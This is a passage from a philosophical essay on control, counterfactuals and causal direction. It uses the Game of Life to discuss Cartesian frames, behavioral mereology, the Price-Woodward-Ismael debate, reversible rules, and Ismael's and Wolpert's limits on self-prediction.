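Richard Ngo separately objected that trees and bacteria also start small and reshape large areas without being intelligent. Flint saw no fundamental difference between them and future AIs in this respect, and said he would call a robot an AI if it gathered resources and reproduced as well as a bacterium. Counting such robots as AIs makes the hypothesis easier to defend but less informative, because "AI" then includes a lot of machinery that doesn't think. For Life, itaibn's objection seems convincing, but the hypothesis is more plausible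 for worlds with more varied surroundings. The control question is worth asking either way.

### A table of options

Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames are a compact way to write down questions like Flint's. In *Cartesian Frames* (2021), a frame C = (A, E, ·) is a table with a row for each of the agent's options a in A and a column for each of the environment's options e in E. The entry a · e is the world that results. For Flint's question, the rows are the ways to fill the corner, the columns are the ways to fill the rest, and the entries are the resulting histories.

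Let S be a set of worlds, such as those that end with a face. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) gives three definitions:

- The agent can ensure S if it has an option a such that a · e is in S for every e.
- The agent can prevent S if it has an option a such that a · e is outside S for every e.
- The agent controls S if it can do both.

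In a small example, the agent sets one of a dead cell's eight neighbours. The environment sets the other seven in one of three arrangements, with one, two or three live cells. The dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are live.

| Agent's cell | One other live neighbour | Two others | Three others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead | w₁: no birth | w₂: no birth | w₃: birth |
| Live | w₄: no birth | w₅: birth | w₆: no birth |

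The agent controls whether its own cell starts live, because the worlds where it does, {w₄, w₅, w₆}, are exactly one row. A birth happens in the worlds {w₃, w₅}. Each row has one world with a birth and two without, so the agent can neither ensure a birth nor prevent one. Yet in two of the three columns, its choice decides whether there is a birth. A part can therefore make a difference in most surroundings without being able to guarantee the result.

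These verdicts depend on which columns we include. Without the third column, the agent can prevent a birth by leaving its cell dead, but it still can't ensure one. With only the second column, it controls whether there is a birth. Flint's 99 per cent similarly lets us ignore a few unfavourable columns after choosing a row.

It also matters whether the agent can look before acting. Suppose there are always two or three other live neighbours. An agent that knew the number could always cause a birth by making its cell live if there were two and dead if there were three. Neither the "live" row nor the "dead" row ensures a birth, so to represent an agent that can look first, we would add a row for this policy, which does ensure one. In Life, a single cell cannot sense anything before its own starting state, but a larger machine could contain sensors. Flint's corner is filled only once, but what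 fills it can include machinery that responds differently to different surroundings.

*Cartesian Frames* also describes how to translate between frames. A morphism from C to D consists of a function g, which turns each agent option in C into one in D, and a function h, which turns each environment option in D into one in C. The two have to match:

g(a) · f = a · h(f) for every a in C and every environment option f in D

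If a ensures S in C, the right side is always in S, so g(a) ensures S in D. Deleting a column or adding a row gives such a morphism from the old table to the new one, so neither change can take away anything the agent could ensure. Mathematicians already knew these tables as Chu spaces and use them for many other structures too.

Charlie Steiner pointed out in a comment on Flint's post that rivals are a problem, and the frame also makes it easy to see why. If one machine had an option that ensures a smile and another had an option that ensures a frown, the world in which both chose those options would have to show both faces. So at most one of them has such an option.

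### Compatible parts

A frame begins with an agent and an environment that already have separate lists of options, whereas *Behavioral Mereology* (Fong, Myers and Spivak, 2021) begins with the whole system, described only by the set of behaviours it can exhibit. Mereology is the study of parts and wholes, and here a part is a way of looking at the system that may treat different behaviours of the whole as the same. For example, if we look only at a rabbit's heart, we can't distinguish fear from exertion.

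Smithe and Gavranović (2019), in *Behavioral Mereology*, a blog post about the same theory, explain the two main relations between parts. Let s be a behaviour of the whole, and write s|P for how it looks on part P. Then

- behaviour a of P is compatible with behaviour b of Q if some s has s|P = a and s|Q = b;
- behaviour a of P ensures a property of Q if s|Q has that property for every s with s|P = a.

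In other words, a ensures a property of Q when a is incompatible with every behaviour of Q that lacks the property. In one of their examples, a bicycle's pedals turn at speed p and its wheels at speed w. The gears have ratio r and the wheels can coast, so the possible behaviours are the pairs (p, w) with w ≥ rp. A pedal speed of p therefore ensures that the wheels turn at rp or faster, and a wheel speed of w ensures that the pedals turn no faster than w/r.

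Ensuring in this sense is different from intervening, which can produce a behaviour outside the set. In the earlier example, three lamps are always all on or all off, so lamp A being on ensures that B is on, and vice versa. This is true whether C controls B directly or through A, so we can't work out from the set of possible behaviours whether B would go off if somebody switched A off by hand.

In Life, a later state can even ensure an earlier one. If Salo and Törmä's patch is present at step 100, it was present at step 0, but pasting it onto the grid at step 100 would not put it there at step 0.

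Gan, Li and Zhu (2026) proved in *The Ultimate Fate of Life Is Not Shared* that two patterns can also be incompatible at any distance. One is a marker that specifies 3,959 cells in an area of 115 by 52, and the other is the same marker rotated 90 degrees. Each can be present at arbitrarily late steps, but at step 4m no grid contains both if they are offset by at most 4m + 20 cells in each direction. After a million steps, this excludes every offset up to 1,000,020 cells.

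The proof works backwards. A marker at a late step must also have been there two steps earlier, and so on. It also requires the earlier grids to contain a strip three cells wide, and this strip gets longer by four cells at each end for every four steps back. One marker requires a vertical strip and the other a horizontal one. Far enough back, the strips cross and require different values for the same cell.

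We could still put both markers far apart on a starting grid. After enough steps, at least one must be gone, whatever is on the rest of the grid. So if two machines each protected one marker, they couldn't both succeed forever, even though their goals concern different places. On a grid of Flint's size with its edges joined, 10⁶⁰ steps are enough to cover every offset, so no starting grid could produce a picture containing both markers after that many steps.

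### When ensuring amounts to an intervention

The two senses of "ensure" agree if the parts can vary independently. Smithe and Gavranović call two parts disjoint if every behaviour of one is compatible with every behaviour of the other. At step 0 in Life, the corner and the rest of the grid are disjoint, because any filling of one can go with any filling of the other. The rule then determines every later step. A filling of the corner therefore ensures a later result, in the sense of a relation between parts, exactly when the corresponding row of the frame ensures it.

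This can fail at later steps because some combinations, such as the köynnös pattern with one cell flipped, have no lawful past. A frame for step 10 can include the flipped cell as an option, but no lawful history from step 0 includes it.

Control also connects directly to single counterfactuals. If an agent controls S, one of its options leads into S in every column and another leads outside S in every column, so switching between them changes whether S is true, whatever the environment does. An agent can ensure S without being able to change whether S is true, because S may happen whatever the agent does. For example, an isolated block will be whole one step later whether one of its corners is live or dead now, so either state of the corner ensures this and the corner has no control over it.

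To apply any of these definitions, we still need a boundary, a readout and a list of surroundings. Flint's 99 per cent also requires a probability for each filling, and the answer could depend on which probabilities we choose. One participant in the forum thread thought clearing would be more feasible in the ash left by a sparse starting grid than in that left by a half-full one.

A frame also takes the agent's options as given. We can treat every filling of Flint's corner as an option because we choose the starting grid from outside. A machine already running in the corner has only one of those fillings. We can list the others as rows, but the frame gives no reason to call them things the machine could do.

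## Whether the answer depends on who is asking

Somebody has to decide which fillings of the corner count as options, and another person could decide differently. That can make claims about what would happen look like matters of opinion. But it is easy to run together three separate claims here:

- A counterfactual has a definite answer only relative to a choice of subsystem, alternatives, held-fixed facts and readout.
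- The choices people make reflect their interests and abilities.
- Causation exists only from the standpoint of an agent.

Someone can accept that counterfactuals are relative to a choice without accepting that causation needs agents. "How far is it?" has no answer until somebody names two places, but that doesn't mean distances exist only for travellers. Similarly, once we have made these choices for an edited Life grid, anyone who runs the rule gets the same answer, and so does a program with no interests.

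What is possible depends on which subsystem we draw the boundary around, even when that subsystem is the person asking. In *Some thoughts on "The Nature of Counterfactuals"*, the pseudonymous writer tailcalled (2022) considers it possible to drink the tea on the table, but somebody in another town would be wrong to think they could drink it. That person can still draw the boundary around tailcalled and correctly conclude that tailcalled could drink the tea.

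*Is Causality in the Map or the Territory?* makes a similar point about a resistor. Its voltage always equals its current times its resistance, but that equation doesn't determine whether the voltage or the current would change if the resistance did. Suppose a 5-ohm resistor carries 2 amps at 10 volts, and somebody replaces it with a 10-ohm one. If the power supply holds the voltage steady, the current falls to 1 amp. If the supply holds the current steady, the voltage rises to 20 volts. Anyone can check these results by swapping the resistor. The modeller mostly decides which questions of this kind a model should answer, although some sets of questions require far less information than others.

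People's interests do affect which questions they ask. Suppose a patient dies for lack of antibiotics. A stranger in a distant city could have saved the patient by bringing some, but we don't usually say that the stranger's absence caused the death. The philosopher James Woodward, whose view is discussed in *Causation, Intervention and Agency* (Price 2014), says this is because we don't treat the visit as a serious possibility. He accepts that this makes ordinary causal claims slightly subjective. But two people who disagree about whether to blame the stranger can still agree that the patient would have lived if the stranger had come.

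### Ramsey on acts and the past

The idea that causation depends on an agent's standpoint goes back to a 1929 paper by Frank Ramsey. Beebee (2015), in *Causation, Projection, Inference, and Agency*, explains the problem he faced. Suppose that when we call one event the cause of another, we are only expressing our habit of inferring one from the other. We infer from a driver's braking that the car will stop, but we also infer from the sound of breaking glass that there is an intruder. Because we infer effects from causes and causes from effects, we can't tell from the inference alone which is which. David Hume avoided this problem by stipulating that causes come before their effects.

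Ramsey looked for the difference in the situation of somebody deciding what to do. In Beebee's example, you bet on a horse yesterday, haven't checked the result, and think it 25 per cent likely that the horse won. Let B be the horse's win and A any act you are now considering. Then

P(B | A) = P(B) = 0.25

You can tear up the betting slip, make a wish, or book a holiday you could afford only if the horse won. None of these makes the win any more or less likely from your point of view. Somebody who sees you book the holiday might take it as a sign that you won, and Ramsey allowed that our acts can be signs of the past to other people, or to ourselves later. But while you are deciding, your choice affects only how likely you think later events are. Ramsey thought the general difference between cause and effect came from the situation we are in when we decide.

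### Agents who face the other way

The philosopher Huw Price developed Ramsey's idea into a view he calls causal perspectivalism, set out in *Causal Perspectivalism* (2005). He divides the world, as a deliberating agent sees it, into an open part, which the agent can settle by choosing, and everything else, which the agent treats as fixed. The fixed part includes whatever the agent knows or could find out before choosing. Acting moves something from the open part to the fixed part.

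For people, the fixed part includes the past, because we have memories and records of the past but not of the future. *How do causes depend on us?* (Ismael, 2015) traces this difference to entropy, which measures roughly how many microscopic arrangements of matter would look the same to us. Entropy is lower when coffee and milk are in separate jugs than when they are mixed, and it rises in the direction we call the future.

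Price then imagines a region of the universe where entropy rises in the opposite direction. Creatures there would probably remember what we call the future and make decisions about what we call the past. They would say that B causes A where we say that A causes B. He argues that if their view is as good as ours, the direction of causation depends on perspective, even if no such creatures exist.

Price's favourite comparison for the concept of a cause is the word "foreigner". People on each side of a border apply it to those on the other side, and neither group is mistaken. Foreigners are real, and we can count them and learn about them, but being foreign is less objective than it seems to somebody who has never travelled. People with no tribes or nations would have no use for the word, and Price thinks that beings who could think but not act would similarly have no use for the concept of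 a cause.

Price's claim is about why we have the concept of causation and what we apply it to, which makes it harder to refute than the claim that causation exists only for agents. He does not hold that causes would vanish if agents did. In a 1993 paper, he and Peter Menzies compared causes to colours. Sunsets were red before anything had eyes, because we apply our own standard of redness to them, but creatures with different eyes might have had different colour concepts.

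In another of Price's examples, we can reach a distant region only through two wormholes. If we send one of two matched clocks through each wormhole, they come out running in opposite directions in time. What we could bring about in that region would then depend on which wormhole we used, and Price doubts that we would have a clear idea of what causes what there.

### Woodward's reply

Woodward holds that causal relations are objective. He agrees that people developed the concept of causation because they could change some things by changing others. But the concept is of a relation that would hold even if nobody could use it or nobody existed. He says that denying this credits people with god-like powers, as if our interest in a connection could create it.

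He also argues that an act can be free without being an intervention. Suppose an experimenter freely chooses to give patients a drug that does nothing, and they recover because being treated makes them feel better. Taking the drug is correlated with recovery but doesn't cause it. To handle this case, we have to require that the experimenter's act affect recovery only through the drug. This requirement concerns the act's causal features, and it would be the same if the wind or a coin toss had decided who got the drug.

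Woodward distinguishes three levels of causal understanding. An agent at the first level understands only that its own acts have regular results. An agent at the second also understands that other agents' acts have the same results. An agent with a fully causal viewpoint understands that the same relation can hold in nature when nobody acts. Price accepts this distinction almost without qualification and thinks his own theory should include it.

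Woodward also objects that if the world contained only correlations, animals would gain no evolutionary advantage from distinguishing causes from correlations. Price replies that "here" and "now" are also missing from an impartial description of the world, yet any creature that has to find its way around needs them. This shows that a concept can be useful even if it depends on our position, but it doesn't show that causation is such a concept.

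Woodward argues convincingly about existence, and Price largely agrees with him there. Woodward's reply about direction is weaker because the drug example assumes that the experimenter acts first and the patients recover later. Price's reversed creatures would define an intervention in the same way, but with the order of events reversed.

### Ways of depending on us

Ismael tries to settle the dispute by separating several ways a claim can depend on the people who make it. A sentence may contain a word such as "here", whose reference changes with the speaker. Its truth may depend on something it doesn't mention, as the truth of "it is raining" depends on a place. Or its truth may have nothing to do with people, although facts about people explain why they care about it. She puts causal claims in the last group.

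Her argument uses a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam. On another planet, a liquid looks and tastes like water and fills the rivers, but has a different chemical make-up. Most people say that it isn't water, whatever the inhabitants call it. Similarly, some relation guides the decisions of Price's reversed creatures as causation guides ours, but it may not be the relation we mean by "cause". Their existence would therefore not show that the reference of our word changes with the speaker.

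Ismael asked students and friends outside philosophy about creatures with a reversed sense of time, and their answers were divided. She thinks this is because nobody has ever had to talk to such a creature, so there is no established usage. Anyone who understands "foreigner" knows that it depends on the speaker's country, but people use "cause" perfectly well without suspecting that it depends on a direction in time.

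She sides with Woodward about what causal claims mean, but with Price about whether the direction of causation is fundamental. She compares the direction of causation to simultaneity. Physicists discovered that whether two distant events happen at the same time depends on a frame of reference, set by a state of motion. That was a discovery about the world, and it did not settle what people had meant by "at the same time". For causation, she takes the frame to be the choice of exogenous variables in Pearl's models. We usually choose earlier variables because we want to know what our acts will lead to, but we can also choose later ones and ask how earlier states vary with them.

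This choice can't fully determine the answer, because modellers can get it wrong. Treating the current as exogenous won't make a voltage supply hold it steady. Ismael herself notes that we can't recover causal models from physical laws merely by choosing a direction in time. That choice may determine whether we work from earlier states to later ones or the reverse, but we still need the details of the circuit.

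### Realism without a neutral observer

Pragmatists explain a concept by what people use it for. DeWitt (2026), in *Pragmatist Realism about Causation*, argues that a pragmatist about causation doesn't have to be a perspectivalist. He holds that Price's main argument depends on an unacceptable premise, and he draws on Woodward for an alternative. On this view, we use human concerns and practices to identify causes, but the relation we identify is objective and doesn't depend on anyone's perspective. DeWitt thinks Ismael's position is consistent with this view. That seems right about what causal claims mean, though Ismael is less of a realist about direction than Woodward.

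Fernandes makes the same general point, that a relation can have a function for us and still be fully real. *Perspectivismo con objetividad, causal y temporal* instead defends an objective kind of perspectivism by distinguishing a perspective from the subjects who can adopt it. Similarly, we can work out what is visible from a mountain top even if nobody has climbed it.

A realist still has to explain where the direction of causation comes from. Papineau (2025), in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, does so without mentioning agents. Suppose that anxiety and weight are uncorrelated in some population, but each is correlated with high blood pressure. If blood pressure influenced both, they would be correlated with each other, and they aren't. So anxiety and weight must each influence blood pressure. The inference doesn't use the order of events in time, but it assumes that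 the study has left out no common causes. If social class affected both anxiety and blood pressure, for example, the same correlations could appear without anxiety affecting blood pressure.

Papineau used to think that causation was just such patterns of correlation, but he now rejects this. Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen since 1800, so they are correlated, but neither affects the other and they have no common cause. He now identifies causation with a structure of laws. The laws determine some quantities from others in a fixed order, and the quantities at the start of that order vary independently of one another. Regardless of who is asking, causation runs from these independent quantities to the ones they determine.

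### A machine with a causal viewpoint

Evans, Milburn and Shrapnel (2021), in *Causal asymmetry from the perspective of a causal agent*, side with Price, but they replace the human agent with a simple machine and describe its physics:

- A battery supplies low-entropy energy, which keeps the other parts ready to respond.
- An actuator does work on the world and loses free energy, the energy available for doing work.
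- A sensor gains free energy when the world does work on it.
- A learning machine looks for a function that leads from the actuator's records to the sensor's records.

Whenever the actuator acts, the learning machine sends a copy of the action's record to an emulator, which predicts what the sensor will register. A comparator checks the prediction against the actual sensor record, and the emulator adjusts itself to reduce the error. When the error is small enough, the function in the emulator is the machine's model of what its actions cause.

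All these parts give off heat as they work, so none of them can run in reverse. Learning makes the machine's output less random but increases the entropy of its surroundings. Learning also can't be perfect, because some noise always remains. In a machine that obeys classical physics, less noise means slower learning. The machine can therefore act only towards the future and learn only about the past, where "future" means the direction in which entropy increases around it.

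Suppose that several machines have identical sensors, actuators and learning machines, and all explore the same system. They should arrive at the same causal relations, within a margin of error, even if each has taken different actions and received different readings. Machines with different parts could arrive at quite different models. One that can only emit and detect light, for example, would find only relations that involve light. Evans and colleagues define a perspective as a class of agents with shared capabilities, and hold that causal relations are objective within a perspective. On their account, causation requires some kind of agent, though not necessarily a human one.

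The model is a good answer to the complaint that Price's view is only about human psychology. It gives less support to the claim that causation needs agents, because a realist would also expect machines of the same class to agree. Thermometers of the same make agree partly because they are built alike, but also because there is a temperature for them to measure. The machine's sense of direction comes from the rise of entropy around it, and entropy can rise in a region that contains no machines.

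### A rule that works in both directions

The Game of Life isn't a fair test of whether direction depends on the agent, because its rule already has a direction, whereas the basic laws of physics work almost equally well in both directions.

We can build a reversible rule out of Conway's. To find a cell's next state, apply Conway's rule to the present grid, then switch the result if the cell was live one step earlier. Write gₜ for the grid at step t, F for Conway's rule, and ⊕ for the operation that makes a cell live if it is live in exactly one of two grids. The new rule is

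gₜ₊₁ = F(gₜ) ⊕ gₜ₋₁

and it follows that

gₜ₋₁ = F(gₜ) ⊕ gₜ₊₁

These are the same instruction with past and future exchanged. A complete state now consists of two successive grids, which together determine the whole history in both directions.

Suppose the grid is empty at step 9 and contains only a block at step 10. The rule then repeats a three-step cycle forever, with one empty step followed by two steps that contain the block. If we kill one corner of the block at step 10, we can either keep the earlier steps and run the rule forwards, or keep the later steps and run it backwards. The table gives the number of live cells.

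| Step | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual history | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Corner killed, earlier steps kept | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Corner killed, later steps kept | 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The edit changes steps 12 and 14 if we keep the earlier steps, and steps 8 and 6 if we keep the later ones. Each altered history breaks the rule exactly once, so the rule gives us no reason to prefer either. Price and Ismael are right that a rule like this has no causal direction built in. But each row is a definite result, and we didn't need an agent to calculate it.

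Any direction has to come from the contents of the grid. Suppose the grid is finite, its edges are joined, and every pair of starting grids is equally likely. Each state has exactly one successor and one predecessor, so every pair of grids is still equally likely at every later step. The cells are then as independent at the end as at the start, and Papineau's account gives no reason to prefer one direction. Price's side should also find no direction, because entropy is already at its maximum and the machine that Evans and colleagues describe would have no source of energy.

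Suppose instead that each cell of the first two grids is live with probability 1/10, independently of the others. Under Conway's rule alone, two adjacent cells would both be live at the next step with probability at least 0.0077, compared with 0.0023 if they were independent. The switching step weakens this correlation but doesn't remove it. The cells start independent and become correlated, so on Papineau's account causation runs away from the start. Any agents on the grid would presumably agree, because they would depend on the same difference between the two ends.

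The two sides disagree only if a grid contains both directions. Suppose steps 0 and 1 hold the same orderly pattern. The history before them is then a mirror image of the history after them, so step −1 is identical to step 2, step −2 to step 3, and so on. If a machine that remembers and acts ever develops after step 1, it has a twin before step 0 that remembers and acts in the opposite direction.

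Price would say that what one twin calls a cause, the other calls an effect, and that neither is mistaken. On Papineau's account, causes lie nearer to the orderly middle in both halves, so a twin who extends its own direction to the other half is wrong. But the twins could agree on every cell of every grid, on the rule, and on which way each of them remembers. Their only remaining disagreement would be whether "cause" should follow the speaker's direction or the local one. No run of the automaton could settle that, which supports Ismael's suspicion that the dispute is partly about a word.

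tailcalled argues that our own universe resembles the grid with a sparse start. The laws of physics are reversible for practical purposes, but hardly any of the possible final states of the universe lead back to an orderly beginning. It would therefore be an extraordinary coincidence if history had somehow been generated from its final state. This is good evidence that the two ends of history differ. Price could still reply that calling the orderly end the beginning already takes our side of the question.

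### Is the idea of a counterfactual circular?

In *The Nature of Counterfactuals*, Chris Leong raises a different worry, that we can't explain counterfactuals without using them. He asks why agents don't adopt crazy counterfactuals, such as the belief that the world would explode if they published a blog post. The natural answer is that agents who reasoned like that would do badly. But to say this, we have to imagine them in various possible worlds and compare the results. We also have to decide which worlds count as possible, and we leave out the silly ones, again, because agents who took them seriously would do badly.

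An agent who starts with a particular set of possible worlds will therefore tend to conclude that it is the right set. Leong accepts that this reasoning is circular but doesn't think the problem is fatal, because any justification eventually either is circular or stops at something unjustified. He compares his position with Kant's view that the mind supplies some of the basic concepts we use to understand the world. Unlike Kant, he thinks we can revise these concepts in light of evidence, as physicists revised the concepts of space and time after Einstein.

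tailcalled replies that people invent counterfactuals but not causality. Evolution doesn't compare imaginary worlds. It produces many organisms with slightly different genes, and those that reproduce more become more common. If organisms that reason about causes reproduce more, we can explain why such reasoning exists without first showing that it is justified. tailcalled concedes that some of the circle may return, because it is natural to say that the organisms spread because of how they reason.

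In the same post, tailcalled argues that one counterfactual choice can justify many others. Suppose we are choosing which program to run, and the program can affect the world only through its outputs. If we choose programs by their consequences, we should prefer one that chooses its outputs by their consequences too. tailcalled admits that the assumptions are unrealistic, since they include unlimited computing power and a program that nobody can read or copy. In a comment on the post, Martín Soto objects that we already need a theory of decision to judge which program does better. The objection is fair, so the argument can extend a way of reasoning we already accept but can't provide the first one.

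I think the best reply to Leong adapts a point Price makes about causation. Critics said his theory was circular, because it explains causes in terms of agents and an agent is something that brings things about. He replied that our ancestors had to be agents, but didn't have to think of themselves as agents. A theorist can use causal language to describe our ancestors, as long as they didn't need that language to start talking about causes. Similarly, an animal or a program can compare alternatives without having the concept of a counterfactual, even if we use that concept to describe what it does.

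In Life, we can define a counterfactual without relying on another one. A program can find the effect of an edit just by running the rule on the actual grid and on the edited one, then comparing the results. Leong's circle remains when we ask why we should compare these alternatives, because a natural answer is that we would do worse with others, which is itself a counterfactual. This makes our justification for choosing the question circular, but the answer to the question is just as definite.

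Another commenter on tailcalled's post suspects that people have trouble with counterfactuals because they take their own behaviour as the main example, run into paradoxes of self-reference, and blame the counterfactuals. A block with a missing corner raises no such paradox, because nothing in the block is trying to work out what the block will do.

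## Why an agent cannot treat its own next action as settled

A machine that tries to work out its own next action may change that action by reaching an answer. The problem is easiest to see when the predictor is separate from what it predicts. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box with a red light and a green light. When someone tells the box which light it will flash, it flashes the other one. Ismael calls this a counterpredictive device, and a short deterministic program is enough to make one.

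A predictor like the one Pierre-Simon Laplace described in 1814 would know the laws of a deterministic world and the position and motion of everything in it. It should be able to calculate which light the box will flash. But if it has to tell the box its prediction, either colour it names will be wrong.

In Life, we can build such a device from a glider gun. We aim the gun's stream across a lane that starts at the predictor, so that a glider sent along the lane collides with one from the stream and both disappear. The predictor sends a glider to announce "the gun's next glider will get past the lane" and sends nothing to announce "it won't". Whichever announcement it makes is false. Conway's rule still gives every starting grid exactly one history, and the predictor is wrong in each of them. Someone watching on a screen can easily predict the outcome, as long as they don't send anything into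 the grid.

A box that hears one of two colours and flashes one of two colours can follow only four rules:

| Rule | Told "green" | Told "red" | Correct announcements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always green | Green | Green | "Green" |
| Always red | Red | Red | "Red" |
| Copy the announcement | Green | Red | Either |
| Do the opposite | Red | Green | None |

If d(p) is the box's response to announcement p, a correct announcement is a solution of p = d(p). Under the last rule, this equation has no solution, so more knowledge or computing power would not help. In the philosopher Michael Scriven's 1965 version, the device instead simulates the predictor's calculation and acts against the result, which led to arguments over whether the device or the predictor could calculate faster. Speed doesn't matter in Ismael's version, because the predictor has to reveal its answer before the box acts.

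### What determinism does not promise

Ismael begins her solution by questioning the predictor. She calls a part of a world a "natural oracle" if it can predict everything in that world's future from knowledge of its past. Pairing an oracle with the box would be like sending information back in time to something designed to falsify it. In stories about time travellers who try to kill their grandfathers, some accident has to stop them, such as slipping on a banana peel, and the world's initial conditions have to lead to that accident. Ordinary deterministic laws don't restrict initial conditions in this way, so Ismael concludes that determinism never guaranteed an oracle.

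Her argument depends on the word "total". In a deterministic world, the total state at one time fixes the future, but a list of events does not, however long it is. Under Newton's laws, there could always be another body, not on the list, whose pull changes what happens next. The list fixes the future only if nothing else exists, and a predictor inside the world can't establish that by collecting more facts. In relativity, where nothing travels faster than light, even an event slightly in the future can depend on things whose influence has not yet reached the predictor.

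The same is true in Life, where influence spreads by one cell per step. If the predictor is a single cell, its state at step 110 can depend on 8,440 starting cells that were too far away to affect it by step 100.

This part of the argument has limits in Life. Some starting grids contain a machine whose memory happens to describe all the other cells correctly, without evidence. On a finite grid with joined edges, influence from every starting cell can reach the machine in a number of steps equal to half the grid's width. Neither would help the machine make a correct announcement to the glider device. Ismael also holds that, in relativity, events beyond the reach of light are not "already" fixed from the predictor's position, because distant places share no single present moment. This doesn't apply to Life, where every cell has a state at every step, whether or not a machine can find it out.

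Her second point does carry over. If every way of calculating an event depends on the prediction itself, the predictor has to predict what it will predict, then revise the prediction in light of that, and so on. An outsider who keeps its prediction to itself doesn't have this problem.

### A limit on every device that answers questions

David Wolpert, who also worked on the scrambling method, proves a more general result. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert 2007) applies it to observation, prediction and memory, because all three involve setting something up and getting an answer. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert 2017) gives a simpler version.

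Let U be a set of possible histories of a world. In history u, let X(u) be the device's setup, including the question someone puts to it. Let Y(u) be its answer, which is 1 for yes and −1 for no, and suppose that each answer occurs in some history. Let Γ(u) be the quantity the question is about, such as the weather at noon. The device infers Γ if, for every value γ that Γ can take, there is a setup x such that

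Y(u) = 1 exactly when Γ(u) = γ, for every u with X(u) = x.

Wolpert's smallest example has three histories:

| History | Setup X | Answer Y | Quantity Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| c | 1 | −1 | 2 |

Setup 1 gives the correct answer to "Is Γ equal to 1?" in both histories where it occurs. Setup 2 gives the correct answer to "Is Γ equal to 2?", which is no, but only because it never occurs in a history where Γ is 2. The definition therefore lets a device get credit for a setup that guarantees the answer in advance.

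Even so, no device can infer everything. Let Γ be the device's own answer, Y. To infer it, the device needs a setup for the question "Is Y equal to −1?" Under that setup, Y would have to be 1 exactly when Y is −1. The setup occurs in at least one history, and either value of Y in that history violates the condition.

The proof doesn't depend on the laws of nature, the device's computing power or the order of events. The limit therefore applies even to a device that answers after the event, or whose input contains the correct answer. Adding a second device for the questions the first gets wrong doesn't remove the limit, because the two together form a device that gives its own answer, and the limit applies to that device too.

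Two devices also cannot infer each other if every setup of one can occur with every setup of the other. If they could, someone could set Alice's device to give the same answer as Bob's, and Bob's to give the opposite answer to Alice's, but two answers cannot be both the same and opposite.

Wolpert also expresses the limit as a question about the future. Let H be the set of states the world could be in at some later time if a computer displays "yes" at time t. Suppose that before t we ask the computer, "Will the world be outside H at the later time?" If it displays "yes", the world will be inside H, so the answer is wrong. If it displays "no", the world will be outside H, so that answer is wrong too, provided that different states always stay different. In Life, different states can merge. If every trace of the display disappears by the later time, a grid that showed "no" can end up in H,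 which makes "no" correct. The proof still holds in Life, because it concerns the answer and not its traces.

The limit is narrow in practice. Wolpert shows that for any one quantity, some possible device infers it. He also rejects an older claim that a prediction about people can't allow for how hearing it will affect them. His reason is that engineers already build controllers that adjust for such effects. In terms of the four rules, a predictor can allow for its own influence whenever p = d(p) has a solution.

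### Starting from the agent

Ismael and Wolpert both describe the predictor as one part of a world. An agent-first account starts instead with an agent that receives observations and takes actions, and it defines claims about the world by how the agent could refute them. "I will take action A" can't be a law for this agent, because it can take action B. "I will take whatever action the function f returns" can't be a law either if the agent can compute f, because it can find the result and then do something else.

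Claims about consequences are different, because if "when I take action A, I will immediately observe O" is false, the agent can discover this by taking A. An agent who can strike a match can refute "if someone strikes the match, it will light", while an agent who can't strike it can't test the claim this way. On this account, the same is true of physical laws. Suppose an agent chooses the height from which to drop an object, and a camera prints out the object's height at every millisecond. The agent can then refute the claim that objects dropped in this apparatus fall with constant acceleration, but not the same claim about the whole universe.

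This makes causal claims depend on what agents can do, as Price's view does, but it also takes "can" for granted. An agent that takes A never sees what B would have led to on that occasion, so the claim about B is refutable only in the sense that the agent could have taken B instead.

The agent may also wonder whether it is a program on some computer, C, whose log records every input and output. In the account, this is the hypothesis "I effectively run on C". If it is true, C's inputs and outputs match the agent's observations and actions at every time, whatever policy the agent adopts. It can be true of several computers at once, for example when they run identical copies of a program.

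Although C is deterministic, an agent running on C cannot find out its next action by simulating C in time to do something else. Simulating t steps of C takes C at least t steps. To find out its action at step 1,000, the agent would have to simulate all 1,000 steps, including those it spends on the simulation. It would get the result only after it had taken the action, so the result could affect only later actions.

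Suppose a much faster computer runs a copy of C and shows the agent the result before step 1,000. The agent's action now depends on what it sees, so the prediction is correct only if p = d(p), where p is the action shown and d(p) is the action the agent takes after seeing p. If the agent always does the opposite of what it sees, no p satisfies this equation.

I think this second argument is stronger. The first assumes the agent has to simulate C step by step, but programs sometimes allow shortcuts. If a program contains the line "at step 1,000, output 0", and nothing can override it, nobody needs to run the first 999 steps to know the output. Ismael raises a similar objection to Seth Lloyd, who argues that we think we are free because we generally can't predict our decisions faster than we can make them. She replies that we would still think we are free if we had a faster method, because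 we could use its result to decide differently.

Ismael accepts that an agent that isn't contrary may correctly predict its next action. In *Author Response to Commentaries* (2025), she says that her husband can predict what she will order in a restaurant, and that she can often predict herself. She considers her choice still open because whether the prediction is right depends on what she orders, not the other way round. An agent that reasons from proofs about its own program faces further problems, even if it isn't contrary.

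### Choices in a determined world

The agent-first account rejects the view from nowhere, a description of the world from no position within it. The computer scientist Gary Drescher accepts such a description and looks for choices inside it. In *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* (2009), he argues that choices can occur in a deterministic universe without violating its laws. He calls the machines that make these choices, including people, choice machines.

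In *Good and Real*, Drescher sketches a computational model of reasoning about what would happen if something were to occur. Everything a choice machine will do is fixed once the system starts. It still makes choices, in his sense, because we can sensibly ask which goal an action served and whether another action would have served it better. We can also ask whether the machine's own claims of the form "if I did X, Y would happen" are true.

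Suppose a machine on a Life grid has stored two such claims: "if I send a glider, that block will disappear" and "if I don't, the block will stay". Its goal is to remove the block, so it sends the glider. We can check both claims by running the grid with and without the machine's glider, but the machine can't, because it has no spare grid. If another glider would have destroyed the block anyway, the second claim was false and the machine didn't need to send its own.

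The two accounts differ over what to treat as basic, not over the result of any experiment. Drescher's is easier to apply to Life, where we are outside the world and can edit it to assess a choice. But to ask whether another action "would have" achieved the goal, we still have to choose the alternatives and the facts to hold fixed.

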